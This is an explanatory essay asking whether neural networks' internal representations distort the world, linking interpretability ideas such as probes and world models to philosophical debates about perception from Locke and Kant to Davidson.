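# Whether the internal representations of learned models distort the world or give the only access to it

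## What are a network's internal representations, and what are the two views of them?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of intermediate lists. The first list encodes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and the last encodes an output, such as a label or a next word. The intermediate lists are the network's internal representations, and everything the network does with an input is done through them. One view is that these representations stand between the network and the world and distort it. The other is that a network can register the world only by having them, so it makes no sense to call them distortions just because they exist. Philosophers of perception have long had a similar dispute. The dispute about networks also has practical consequences for interpretability, the field that tries to work out what networks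 compute by looking inside them.

### From input to output

A computer stores a greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, as 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The first layer of a network that classifies digits computes a new list from these numbers. For each new number, it takes a weighted sum of the old ones and then, in many networks, replaces a negative result with zero. Researchers call the list that a layer produces for a given input its activations, and each place in the list a neuron. The next layer does the same to the first layer's activations, and so on, until the last layer produces ten numbers, a confidence score for each possible digit. In a simple network like this, only the first layer takes the image as input.

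Neurons respond to different patterns depending on their depth in the network. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of the patterns that activate different layers of AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. Early layers responded to edges and deeper ones to increasingly complex patterns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability.

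A sentence takes a different route. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, the program first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each. In "The river had burst its bank", the list for "bank" starts out the same as it would in a sentence about money. Each layer then adds to it twice. An attention module adds information from other positions, here perhaps from "river", in proportions that it computes afresh for every input. A second block, called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the result at each position separately. If h stands for the activations that enter a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

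h′ = h + Attention(h), and the layer's output is h′ + MLP(h′).

The activations at any depth are therefore the starting lists plus everything the layers have added so far. These additions can make the numbers at "bank" differ between a text about floods and one about loans. The network uses the final numbers at the last position to compute a score for every possible next token.

A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them over many examples, each time in a direction that reduces the error of the output. As Barez and colleagues put it, engineers choose how the network learns but not what it learns. A middle layer comes to respond to edges, or to the sense of a word, because this helps reduce the error at the output. The error measure usually applies only to the output, so it does not check whether the layers in between are accurate.

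### Three meanings of "distortion"

Anyone who says that a representation distorts has to name the thing it departs from. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a scheme that helps. W is the state of the world. X is the input, which a camera or some other process of observation makes out of W. Z is the internal state that the network computes from X, and Y is the output it computes from Z:

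W → X → Z → Y

One of their examples is a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner. W is a real living room, X is the image from the robot's camera, and Y is a set of commands to its motors. Z includes a simplified floor plan with the robot's position on it. To extend the example, suppose the room has a large mirror on one wall and a sock on the carpet.

An observer who says that Z distorts might mean only that Z differs from X. The camera delivers thousands of brightness values, while the plan holds a few coordinates and omits the colour of the curtains. The observer might instead mean that Z is wrong about W. The mirror shows a second room, so the plan has open floor where there is a wall, and the robot drives into the glass. Or the observer might mean that Z leaves out something the task needs. Everything on the plan may be true, but the brush jams because the plan has no entry for the sock.

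A representation can have one of these faults without the others. A network that copied the camera image into Z unchanged would match its input exactly but keep the mirror's false room. A plan without the curtains differs from the input, but it is not wrong about the room and lacks nothing that a vacuum cleaner needs. So the fact that a network transforms its input, as every network does, is not by itself evidence that it gets the world wrong.

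### Vehicle, content and "feature"

Machine-learning researchers often call any pattern of activations a representation. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, for an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, adopt the narrower use and borrow philosophers' distinction between the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, and the content, which is what it represents. On a paper map, the vehicle is the ink and the content is the terrain. In the robot, the vehicle is some numbers in Z, and the content might be that the sofa is two metres ahead.

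Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for a property that a network's activations register and for the part of the network that registers it. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. In a well-known 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues, weights connect features to one another, which puts features inside the network, but the paper also mentions dog-related features such as heads, which belong to dogs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) says that a satisfactory definition is hard to find and considers three: any function of the input, an interpretable property, or a property to which a large enough network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Researchers who agree that features are inside the network still disagree about which part of it they are. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions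 (fixed patterns across many neurons) and components of circuits among the candidates.

The distinction between vehicle and content matters here because only the content can be wrong about the world. A vehicle need not resemble its content, just as the word "red" need not be red. Suppose a researcher finds that a network spreads its response to dogs over hundreds of neurons, each of which also responds to unrelated things. This finding is about the vehicle, but if "feature" can mean either vehicle or content, readers can easily take it to mean that the network fails to distinguish dogs from something else.

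### Probes and world models

Researchers usually look for content with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. They run labelled inputs through the network, record the activations at one layer, and fit the probe, often just a weighted sum, to predict the labels. If the probe then succeeds on fresh inputs, the activations carry the information in a fairly accessible form. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than that, because the information may be a by-product that no later layer uses, and a sufficiently complex probe may compute the property itself.

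An intervention gives stronger evidence. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. They then held the neuron at a fixed value while the network generated text. According to Li and colleagues, a value of one produced positive text and a value of zero produced negative text.

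The input consisted only of characters, and the reviewers' feelings were part of what produced them. Researchers speak of a world model when internal states preserve the structure of what produces the input, not just of the input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term for internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world.

Performance alone cannot show that a network has a world model. Li and colleagues, who propose formal criteria for the term, point out that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and that it would not be helpful to say such a program models the game. The table would also be useless for any sequence missing from it. Researchers look for world models largely because they want to know whether a network that does well on its tests will still do well when the situation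 changes.

### The filter view, the only-access view and direct realism

The filter view is modeled on indirect realism, the theory that people perceive things only by way of something in the mind. In an example from *Objects of Perception*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coffee cup on a desk causes a two-dimensional yellow item in the mind, and the person directly perceives that item. The filter view gives Z the same role. The later layers have only Z to work on, so if two different rooms produce the same Z, those layers cannot recover the difference and the robot will move identically in both. Training shaped Z to lower an error score, which does not guarantee that Z is accurate, and the network has no other way to check Z against the room. Whether the plan is right or the mirror has corrupted it, the later layers receive a list of numbers. The filter view concludes that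 they respond only to the list, and never to the room, even when all goes well. *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023) describes a similar argument in deep learning, that a brain must build internal models because perception is indirect. It also points out that this picture assumes an external reality with a structure one could know independently of how the mind relates to it.

The only-access view disputes that assumption. To register something is to change state in response to it. A vacuum cleaner whose internal states did not vary with the room would have no access to the room and would behave the same way in every room. The input X is also a representation, a set of numbers that a lens and a sensor produced from light. Anyone who wants to compare Z with the room must look at the room or measure it, which also relies on representations. *z is not the cause of x*, an essay on the forum LessWrong,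 says that humans also have no direct access to the physical realm. If every possible view of W is a representation, then "distorted" cannot simply mean "represented", because it would apply to every view. The word can still describe particular errors, such as the one the mirror causes in the robot, which a bumper or a tape measure will reveal.

Direct realism, a third position, holds that a perceiver's internal states make it aware of things themselves, not of the states. *The Problem of Perception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) describes a white wall that looks yellow in peculiar lighting. An indirect realist infers that the person must be aware of something yellow. Intentionalists, who defend one version of direct realism, reply that nothing yellow need exist, because the person sees the white wall and the experience represents it as yellow. By the same reasoning, the robot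 uses Z to steer around a living room and needs no inner viewer to inspect the plan. The theory is about conscious experience, which we need not attribute to a vacuum cleaner, but the comparison requires only that a state can be about the room without first being about itself.

All three positions accept that networks make mistakes. On the filter view, a mistake is a sign of what internal states do all the time, while on the other two it is a failure of states that can also succeed.

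### When a network's concepts do not match human ones

Someone who inspects a network has to decide whether a mismatch with human concepts counts as an error, which can be hard. In one famous case, researchers changed the pixels of a picture of a panda by amounts too small for people to notice, and an image classifier labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces such apparent misperceptions to patterns in the data that predict the label very well, although they are brittle and people cannot make sense of them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reports two findings that make this explanation hard to dismiss. Networks that learned only from manipulated images classified new natural images well. When the researchers removed the brittle patterns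 from the training data, the resulting networks resisted manipulation better but classified natural images less accurately.

Suppose an inspector finds a direction in a network's activations that tracks such a pattern but corresponds to no human concept. An inspector who holds the filter view has a reason to distrust the direction and will probably judge it by human categories, because no others are available. But the filter view does not justify that choice, because human perception would be a filter too. On the only-access view, human categories are one more set of representations, and a disagreement between two sets does not show which of them, if either, is wrong about W. Barez and colleagues similarly define a concept so that it need not match any category people can name.

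Neutrality does not settle the case in the network's favour, though. Buckner compares some of these patterns to lens flares, which come from the camera rather than the scene. A flare can still help with prediction, since it indicates a bright light near the edge of the frame, so predictive success cannot show by itself that a pattern belongs to the object. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of the artefacts that deep learning produces before they can tell which patterns are artefacts. Without one, an inspector who finds a strange direction risks either deleting information about pandas or trusting an artefact.

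## Does knowing the world only through representations mean not knowing it as it is?

Defenders of the filter view argue that because a network, like a person, registers things only through its own internal states, it does not register them as they are. Philosophers have debated this inference since the seventeenth century, nearly always using the human mind as the example. Most accept the premise, but they disagree about what further premise the conclusion requires and whether that premise is true.

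### The veil of perception

In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes noticed that a vivid dream can convince a sleeper as fully as waking life does, and he imagined a powerful deceiver who produces all his experiences. Later philosophers replaced the deceiver with scientists who stimulate a brain in a vat. In all such stories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception*, things appear to the perceiver just as they normally do, but the beliefs the perceiver would naturally form are badly wrong. The perceiver therefore cannot tell from experience alone whether one of these stories is true.

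John Locke, in Book IV of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), took it as evident that the mind's only immediate objects are its own ideas, and inferred that our knowledge concerns only them. By an idea he meant whatever the mind has before it when it perceives or thinks. He was not a sceptic about the outer world. He held that things cause our ideas, and that our ideas of shape and motion resemble qualities in the things, while our ideas of colour and taste do not.

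The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces how ordinary talk leads towards Locke's premise in small steps. We begin by treating a shabby appearance as a feature of a house. Then we notice that things can appear other than they are, and we start to treat the appearance as a state of the person looking. The appearance then seems to be all that the person is directly aware of, and the house something they have to infer. Philosophers call this supposed barrier between the person and the house the veil of perception.

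George Berkeley pointed out in 1710 that if we perceive only ideas, we can never compare an idea with a material thing to see whether the two are alike. He added that an idea can resemble only another idea, since it is hard to see how a colour or a felt shape could be like something nobody can perceive. He concluded that there is no material thing behind our ideas, and that a table is a collection of ideas.

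Few people have accepted his full conclusion, but his objection also weakens the claim that representations distort. To call a portrait distorted, a critic has to know something about the sitter's face. If people have only ideas, nobody can compare them with the things they represent, so Locke's premise supports "our ideas distort things" no more than it supports "our ideas are accurate".

### Direct realism

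Why accept that the mind perceives only its own ideas? The usual support is the argument from illusion, which for the white wall that looks yellow runs as follows:

1. The wall looks yellow to the viewer.
2. When something looks yellow to a person, that person is aware of something that really is yellow.
3. The wall is not yellow.
4. So the viewer is aware of something other than the wall.

The argument's last step extends this conclusion to ordinary seeing, on the grounds that seeing a wall that really is yellow can be just like seeing one that only looks yellow. Philosophers called the inner yellow item a sense-datum, and many of them made sense-data the foundation of all other knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers now think the notion faces severe and perhaps insurmountable problems.

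The argument depends mainly on its second premise, the Phenomenal Principle. In 1932, H. H. Price thought it obvious that when a table appears brown to him, he is acquainted with an actual instance of brownness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a possible reply, that an illusion involves only an appearance of brownness. Similarly, a report of a fire can be false without being about a real fire somewhere else. Blurred vision offers a related example, since a short-sighted person who takes off her glasses in a churchyard sees the same churchyard less well and does not seem to be looking at a new, blurred object.

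Hallucination is a harder problem for the direct realist than illusion, because there is no object to misperceive. Crane's *What is the Problem of Perception?* describes perception as seeming to be an openness to the world, a relation to things that exist. If the same kind of experience can occur when nothing is there, it is hard to see how perception could essentially be such a relation. Intentionalists answer that a hallucination represents something that does not exist. Naive realists, who hold that the oak itself is part of the experience of seeing an oak, deny that a hallucination is the same kind of experience, even if the person cannot tell the two apart.

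Naive realism is compatible with the large amount of neural processing that takes place between the eye and the experience. French and Phillips point out in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science* that naive realism is a theory of what an experience is, not of what causes it. A veil of perception would require an extra object of awareness at the perceiver's end of the causal chain, and the length of the chain does not show that there is one.

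*A new objection to representationalist direct realism* argues that representational theories of perception, once spelled out, conflict with the claim that perception is direct. It also notes that in cognitive science "direct perception" is the slogan of radicals who reject representations altogether. Intentionalists cannot answer this argument just by denying that there are inner objects of awareness, because it does not depend on them. The argument may well show that intentionalists should give up the word "direct", but that would not make a wall unknowable, because a perceiver could perceive it indirectly and still be right about its colour.

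### Kant and the conditions of experience

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that to experience objects at all, a mind must contribute space and time, the forms in which we receive sensations, and twelve basic concepts, or categories, such as cause and substance. Leibniz had treated sense experience as a confused version of a reality that the pure intellect can grasp clearly, but Kant thought that without the forms we would have no experience of any object, clear or confused, just as a chess player freed from the rules would have no truer chess moves to make.

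Yet Kant also wrote that we know only appearances and never things in themselves, which seems to mean that appearances hide the world from us. *The Loss of the Great Outdoors* (Lovat, 2017) describes two ways to read him. On the two-worlds reading, things in themselves make up a separate realm that somehow causes the appearances. F. H. Jacobi attacked this view in 1787, complaining that he needed things in themselves to enter Kant's system but could not stay in it with them. Kant says that we can know nothing of things in themselves, but he also says that they exist, are not in space or time, and affect us.

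On the two-aspects reading, which Lovat takes from Henry Allison, there is only one set of objects, which we can consider in two ways. We consider a tree as an appearance when we consider it as something that beings with our forms of perception can know, and as it is in itself when we leave that relation out. The two notions go together because an appearance has to be an appearance of something. Hanna (2006), in *Kant, Science, and Human Nature*, also defends a reading of Kant on which we directly perceive the everyday world and do not need a hidden one behind it.

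Kant falls on opposite sides of this question depending on how he is read. He holds an extreme filter view if he means that there are two worlds, but is close to the only-access view if he means two aspects of one world, because on that reading the forms of experience do not stand between us and anything.

Kant's critics raise an objection to either version that they call the neglected alternative. Even if space is a form that the mind brings to experience, the world might also have that form. Lovat reports that Allison allows something like this, holding that things in themselves could be spatial even though we cannot represent them as spatial.

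### Hegel on instruments and media

G. W. F. Hegel opens the Introduction to the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) by attacking the hope that, if the mind alters what it knows, we can study the alteration and correct for it. He says people imagine knowledge either as an instrument that works on its object or as a medium through which the object's light reaches us. Either way, they fear that knowledge changes the object, and they propose to find out what it contributes and subtract that.

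If knowledge is an instrument, removing its effects is like carving a block of marble to get to know it and then undoing the carving. We have the original block back and know it no better than before. If knowledge is instead a medium that bends light on its way to us, that light is our only contact with the thing. Findlay's *Phenomenology of Spirit Analysis of the Text* gives Hegel's point that if we remove the way truth affects us, nothing at all remains.

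Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much the filter covers. Consider a surveyor whose camera lens bends straight lines. She photographs a chessboard, measures the same board with a ruler, and works out where the lens puts each point. If a point at position w lands in the image at z = f(w), and no two points land in the same place, she can run the rule backwards on every later photograph:

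w = f⁻¹(z)

Subtraction works here, and she ends up knowing more than she learned from the raw photograph. If the lens also blurs, so that different points land on the same spot, she can only narrow w down to a set of possibilities. Hegel's argument does not apply to her procedure, because she could also use the ruler to find w.

Now suppose that the filter covers every way of finding anything out, so the surveyor has no ruler to check against. To learn f she would need pairs of w and z, and she only ever gets z. She cannot correct for the filter or tell how strongly it distorts, or whether it distorts at all. This is Berkeley's difficulty again, and it means that nobody in her position could have discovered that all representation is distortion.

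A more cautious sceptic can still say that, for all anyone knows, the filter might distort. Hegel replies that the fear of error rests on assumptions of its own, above all that knowledge is separate from truth, and he asks why we should not doubt the sceptic's doubt as well. The question is fair, but it shifts the burden of proof without showing that our representations are right.

It is also unclear whether the argument defeats Kant, though readers usually take him to be its target. Aldouri notes in *Hegel's natural assumption* that the Introduction never names Kant and that its opening is too general to engage exactly with any one system. On the two-aspects reading, Kant's forms are not a medium between two things, so there is nothing to subtract.

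### "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see"

In 1985 the Australian philosopher David Stove held a competition to find the worst argument in the world, with entries judged equally on how bad the argument was and how many philosophers had endorsed it. He awarded the prize to himself for the argument that we can know things only as they relate to us, or through our forms of perception, or under our concepts, and therefore cannot know them as they are in themselves. Franklin (2002) recounts the competition in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World* and quotes Alan Olding's caricature of the argument: "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see." Stove's own parody was that we can eat oysters only under the physiological and chemical conditions for eating, and therefore cannot eat them as they are in themselves.

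The general pattern, which Lovat quotes from Alan Musgrave, shows where the fault lies:

1. You cannot do X to things unless a condition C holds.
2. Therefore you cannot do X to things as they are in themselves.

The argument omits a substantial premise that it needs to reach its conclusion, namely that whatever we know under condition C differs from how we take it to be. The stated premise does not imply that C changes the things we know or makes our beliefs about them false. A photographer has to stand somewhere to photograph a mountain, but it does not follow that the ridge in the picture has a shape that the mountain lacks.

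The phrase "as they are in themselves" can hide the gap in the argument because it has two senses. It can describe what someone knows, the thing's real properties, or a way of knowing that uses no senses or concepts. If it describes the way of knowing, the conclusion follows, but it means only that we cannot know things without any means of knowing them. If it describes the properties, the conclusion is alarming but does not follow. The argument seems strong to readers who accept the conclusion in the harmless sense and then take it in the alarming one. Stove's purest example is Berkeley's argument that nobody can conceive of a tree existing unconceived, because whoever tries is conceiving of it. It does not follow that the tree is a thought just because thinking of it requires one.

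Some versions of the argument appeal to causes instead of concepts. They hold that because our beliefs come from brains and social pressures, we can learn only about those causes from them. Franklin answers with the example of a pocket calculator. Its wiring explains why it displays 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, but a full explanation must also mention that 2 + 2 is 4, because the designers arranged the wiring to follow arithmetic. When the calculator gets a sum wrong, a fault in the wiring is enough to explain the error. So a belief's causal history does not, by itself, count against its truth.

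Stove and Musgrave count Kant among the main philosophers who commit this fallacy. Franklin largely clears him, because Kant reached his view by other arguments, such as those concerning geometry and the contradictions that arise from reasoning about the world as a whole. Lovat defends Kant on the two-aspects reading, in which "things as they are in themselves" means things considered apart from the conditions under which we can know them. It is true by definition that we cannot know things considered that way, so Kant commits no fallacy. Lovat concedes that Kant does commit it on the two-worlds reading.

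Paul Guyer and Rae Langton have objected that Allison's Kant reaches his conclusion too easily, by turning a claim about reality into a matter of definition. Allison answers that the definition rests on a substantive argument against measuring human knowledge by what a god would know without any particular way of perceiving. That seems a good reply, but if there is no standard of perspective-free knowledge for us to fall short of, then "we cannot know things in themselves" no longer describes a loss. Lovat still writes that, for all we know, things in themselves could be any way or no way at all. This is hard to square with the reading he defends, because it makes them sound hidden again.

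Franklin thinks that exposing the fallacy still leaves the problem of how we manage to see, given that we have eyes. On his account, Stove and Wittgenstein deny that we were ever cut off from the world. They hold that we are in contact with it as a thermostat is, and that science can fill in the details. Franklin objects that, whether a head is human or robotic, perceptual experience depends on what is inside it, and that calling the experience's relation to the outside "direct" does not help.

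Descartes relied on God to guarantee the connection between our representations and the world, and Franklin cites a similar modern argument from Richard Taylor. A train passenger sees stones on a hillside that spell out a welcome to Wales. If she thinks they rolled there by chance, she cannot also treat them as evidence that she is entering Wales. Taylor argues that, likewise, we cannot treat our senses as evidence about the world if we think nobody designed them. But tree rings are good evidence of a tree's age, even though nobody designed them to be, because they vary reliably with the years.

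The remaining strategy is to treat the outer world as the best explanation of experience, much as physicists inferred atoms from the jittering of pollen grains in water. Franklin calls this more moderate than the other two strategies, but he thinks it has a problem too, because philosophers understand such inferences poorly. They cannot yet say convincingly why Berkeley's explanation of experience is worse than the ordinary one.

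### Do concepts get in the way?

Even if all this is true of the senses, concepts might still impose an order of their own. Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, thought that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics that can't be matched up with that of English. But Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, notes that Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. Davidson also considers the idea that every language distorts reality. This would imply that only a mind without concepts or categories could grasp reality undistorted, and he thinks a theory that leads to such a featureless mind must have started from a false premise.

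Davidson's main argument is against two accounts of how a conceptual scheme relates to the raw material of experience. On the first, the scheme organises the material. Davidson objects that organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, so the material must already contain distinct items, and a language that deals in those items will be much like ours. On the second, the scheme fits the material. He replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. A rival scheme would then be largely true but untranslatable, and he argues that we have no grasp of what truth in a language would be apart from translation into a language we know.

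Davidson also considers whether two conceptual schemes might differ only in part. In his example, a companion points to a passing ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar two-masted boat. If his eyesight is good and his view clear, he probably uses the word differently and has made no mistake about the masts. To interpret him, we have to assume that he is right about most things, and we can identify a particular error or an unusual use of a word only against that background. Nothing then forces us to attribute a disagreement to his concepts rather than his beliefs. Davidson concludes that the contrast between a scheme and an uninterpreted reality makes no sense, and that giving it up restores our unmediated touch with familiar objects.

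In *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, Wang (2009) argues that Davidson refuted only the notion of a conceptual scheme as a set of sentences that speakers hold true. Wang takes a scheme to be the framework that determines which sentences can be true or false. A Western physician who hears that an excess of yin in the spleen causes pain there will not call the sentence false, because she cannot tell what would make it true. Followers of the two medical traditions still share the everyday experience of bodies and pain, despite their different theories. That experience already involves concepts, so it is not neutral raw material.

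Davidson could answer that the physician might learn what her colleague counts as an excess of yin and then judge the sentence for herself. He could also point out that Wang describes the case in English. The case still shows that a difference between schemes need not be a list of disagreements. But Davidson and Wang both reject the idea of a veil between us and the world, which matters more for the question of distortion. Davidson rejects it by giving up schemes, while Wang keeps them and writes that we can be connected to the world only through conceptual schemes.

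### The argument with a network in place of the mind

*The Dynamics of Neural Codes in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, a physics thesis (Barrios Morales, 2024), brings the veil of perception and the realist replies to it into a study of neural representations. The thesis divides perception into two stages: a system translates a stimulus into a pattern of activity, and then conscious experience arises. Its experiments test the first stage in reservoir computers, artificial networks in which a pool of interconnected units responds to an input and a simple trained readout interprets the response. They examine whether small changes in the input produce small, gradual changes in the activity. The thesis finds that these smooth representations and the best performance occur together, when the network's dynamics are close to a critical point, the boundary between two regimes of activity.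 This result concerns how the representation Z relates to the input X. It leaves open whether Z is right about the world W, because a smooth representation can still include a room that doesn't exist, such as one seen in a mirror.

With W for the world and Z for the network's internal state, the sceptical argument becomes:

1. The network's output depends on W only through Z.
2. So the network registers W only by means of Z.
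3. So the network does not register W as it is.

Engineers can confirm the first line of the argument from the network's wiring, and the second line restates the first. The third does not follow, for the reason Stove gave. It would need the added premise that what Z registers differs from what is there. Whether that is true depends on the particular network and its surroundings, so the argument cannot settle it in advance for all networks.

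Defenders of the filter view are right that different rooms can produce the same Z. This shows that Z leaves some facts about the room unknown, but a representation can be incomplete without being wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner's floor plan can omit the curtains and still have the sofa in the right place. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees can be correct even though it registers nothing about the furniture.

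The neglected alternative also has a counterpart in image networks, many of which search for the same small patterns at every position in a picture. Engineers build this in before the network has seen any data, so the network brings this form to its input. The form also matches the world reasonably well, because a cup does not change its shape when someone moves it along a shelf. So the fact that a network contributes something of its own is no evidence that the contribution is false.

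Davidson's argument applies less easily to networks because it depends on treating speakers as people who hold sentences true, and activations are not sentences. But part of it still applies: a researcher who could not match any of a network's states to anything in its surroundings would have little reason to call them representations, and so no reason to call them distorted representations.

### Finding errors from inside and outside

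We cannot compare a representation with the world as it is apart from all representation, but we can still find errors by comparing representations with one another. A straight stick partly in water looks bent but feels straight, and the two impressions cannot both be right. Hegel's account of how knowledge tests itself is similar, since both the claim and the standard for judging it fall within consciousness. Findlay admits that Hegel's passage looks like pure subjective idealism, with ideas checked only against other ideas. He offers another interpretation, in which things are always more or less adequately present to us and we replace a less adequate view with a better one.

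Such comparisons are most useful when the two sources fail in different circumstances. A second camera of the same kind would also show the false room in the robot's mirror, so its agreement with the first would prove little, but a bumper would hit the glass. A wall would explain both the image and the bump, whereas open floor would explain only the image. This is an inference to the best explanation, with the weaknesses that Franklin describes. It also cannot rule out an error that every available source shares, but the mere possibility of such an error is a reason for caution about every belief, not just about a network's internal states.

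An engineer can compare a network's representation with what it represents, for example by looking at a robot's internal floor plan and then at the room, whereas Locke could not step outside his own mind to compare an idea with its cause. *Semiotics Networks Representing Perceptual Inference* (2023) models perception as a cycle in which a system forms an internal representation and then takes it as its next input. The paper draws the same contrast between people, whose inner representations are hidden from others, and the model, whose representations can be displayed.

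The definition of a world model that Li and colleagues propose depends on this outside position. They let a function α stand for the camera, which turns a state of the room w into an image α(w). Another function, φ, turns the same state into the simplified floor plan that a correct model would contain. If g is what the network computes from the image, then the network has the plan right when both routes lead to the same place:

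g(α(w)) = φ(w)

At the mirror, φ applied to the actual room gives a wall, while g applied to the image gives open floor. "Distorted" therefore has a definite, testable meaning for the robot, which it lacked in Locke's account, where the mind has access only to its own ideas.

The engineer who applies φ also sees the room from a particular point of view. She chose to put walls and furniture on the plan and leave out the curtains, and she knows where the walls are because she has looked or measured. If the mirror is large and clean enough, she too may mistake it for a doorway and mark the robot's plan as correct, and the error may go unnoticed until she or the robot runs into the glass.

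## Are a network's internal states about the world, or only about its input?

A network's internal states can distort the world, or give access to it, only if they are about the world. A robot's floor plan, for example, can be wrong about a living room only if it is a plan of that room. If the robot's internal states only summarised its camera image, they might summarise it badly, but a reflection in a mirror could not make them false, because the reflection is part of the image. Many philosophers and computer scientists doubt that internal states are about the world, especially in language models trained only on text.

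### What gives an internal state its content?

On the simplest account, a state is about whatever it carries information about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures this by mutual information. The entropy of a variable, H, is the average surprise at learning its value. If W is some fact about the world and Z is an internal state, the information that Z carries about W is the amount of surprise that Z removes:

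I(W, Z) = H(W) − H(W|Z)

Suppose a square on a game board is equally likely to hold a black disc or a white one, so H(W) is one bit. A state that always matches the disc's colour carries the full bit of information. A state that matches the colour nine times in ten carries about 0.53 bits, and one that matches it half the time carries none.

Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. Information is symmetrical, so if it were enough, fire would represent smoke just as much as smoke represents fire. Information alone also can't explain how a representation could be wrong. The robot's "open floor" state comes on in front of both open floor and mirrors, so it indicates only that one or the other is ahead, which is true whenever the state is on.

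Another account starts from maps, which work because the relations among their marks match the relations among places. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the standard biological example, the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell fires mostly when the rat is in one particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots excite each other strongly, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the rat's surroundings. The cells themselves need not be physically arranged that way. In several models of route planning, the brain runs through these connections offline to find the shortest way to a goal.

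### Why a matching structure is not enough

Structural matches are far too easy to come by. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Take any relation R among n things, such as "is north of" among n towns. Take any other n things, such as n patterns of activation in a network. Pair them off with a one-to-one function f, and define a new relation R′ among the patterns:

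R′(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds.

Under R′, the patterns have exactly the same structure as the towns. The construction used only the fact that the two sets are the same size, so we learn only how many patterns there are when we are told that some relation with this structure exists among them. By this standard, any network with enough states would be a map of the Baltic ports, and an equally good map of anything else with as many parts.

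One remedy is to restrict which relations count, as Li and colleagues do in their 2025 definition of a world model. The output of a probe g applied to Z must match the correct plan, φ(w). If g could be any function, a researcher could choose one at random and define φ to match its output. Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. Often g is a weighted sum of activations, and φ can be a function that people can readily describe.

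Requiring the relations to be simple rules out most of Newman's gerrymandered ones, but not coincidental matches. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the match were perfectly simple, the frog's brain would not represent asteroids. Williams and most other defenders of the map account say that the system must also exploit the match. Its processing has to respond to the internal relations, and the system has to succeed at its task because those relations match the outside ones. If neurons differed slightly in hue, their hues might line up with something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the hue of a neuron.

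This requires a standard of success. Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, finds it in the history that shaped the behaviour. Frogs snap at small dark flying things, and the habit survived because most of those things were flies. Catching flies therefore counts as success, and a frog that snaps up a speck of ash has made a mistake. Likewise, if training preserved the robot's "open floor" state because driving forward in that state usually led across open floor, then the state means open floor, and it is false when the robot is in front of the mirror.

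Yetman's conditions are similar to Shea's, but require robust behaviour rather than success. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but the map is still a map of Toronto. So a system's errors don't by themselves show that its representations distort the world. A robot that turns left whenever its plan shows a door on the right may have an accurate plan but use it wrongly.

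According to Yetman, representation is the right explanation for behaviour that holds up under many small changes of circumstance. For example, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by different routes in different conditions. An explanation based on its muscles would have to change for every route, whereas a goal and a sense of where things are explain them all. The rival explanation of language models is that they look up memorised sequences in a kind of table, with some randomness. Yetman argues that this explanation fails in some key cases, but stays neutral on whether a model's representations are about the world or only about the text.

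### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that a language model's internal states are only about text in 2020. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It doesn't understand English, but it learns statistically which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one speaker in the other's place. Its answers may be convincing, but it has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

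A defender of the model might reply that the word "coconut" carries information about coconuts, so a state that tracks the word also tracks the fruit indirectly. Williams sees a serious obstacle to this reply, because people constantly write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, and so a word's appearance is only loosely linked to the presence of the thing it names.

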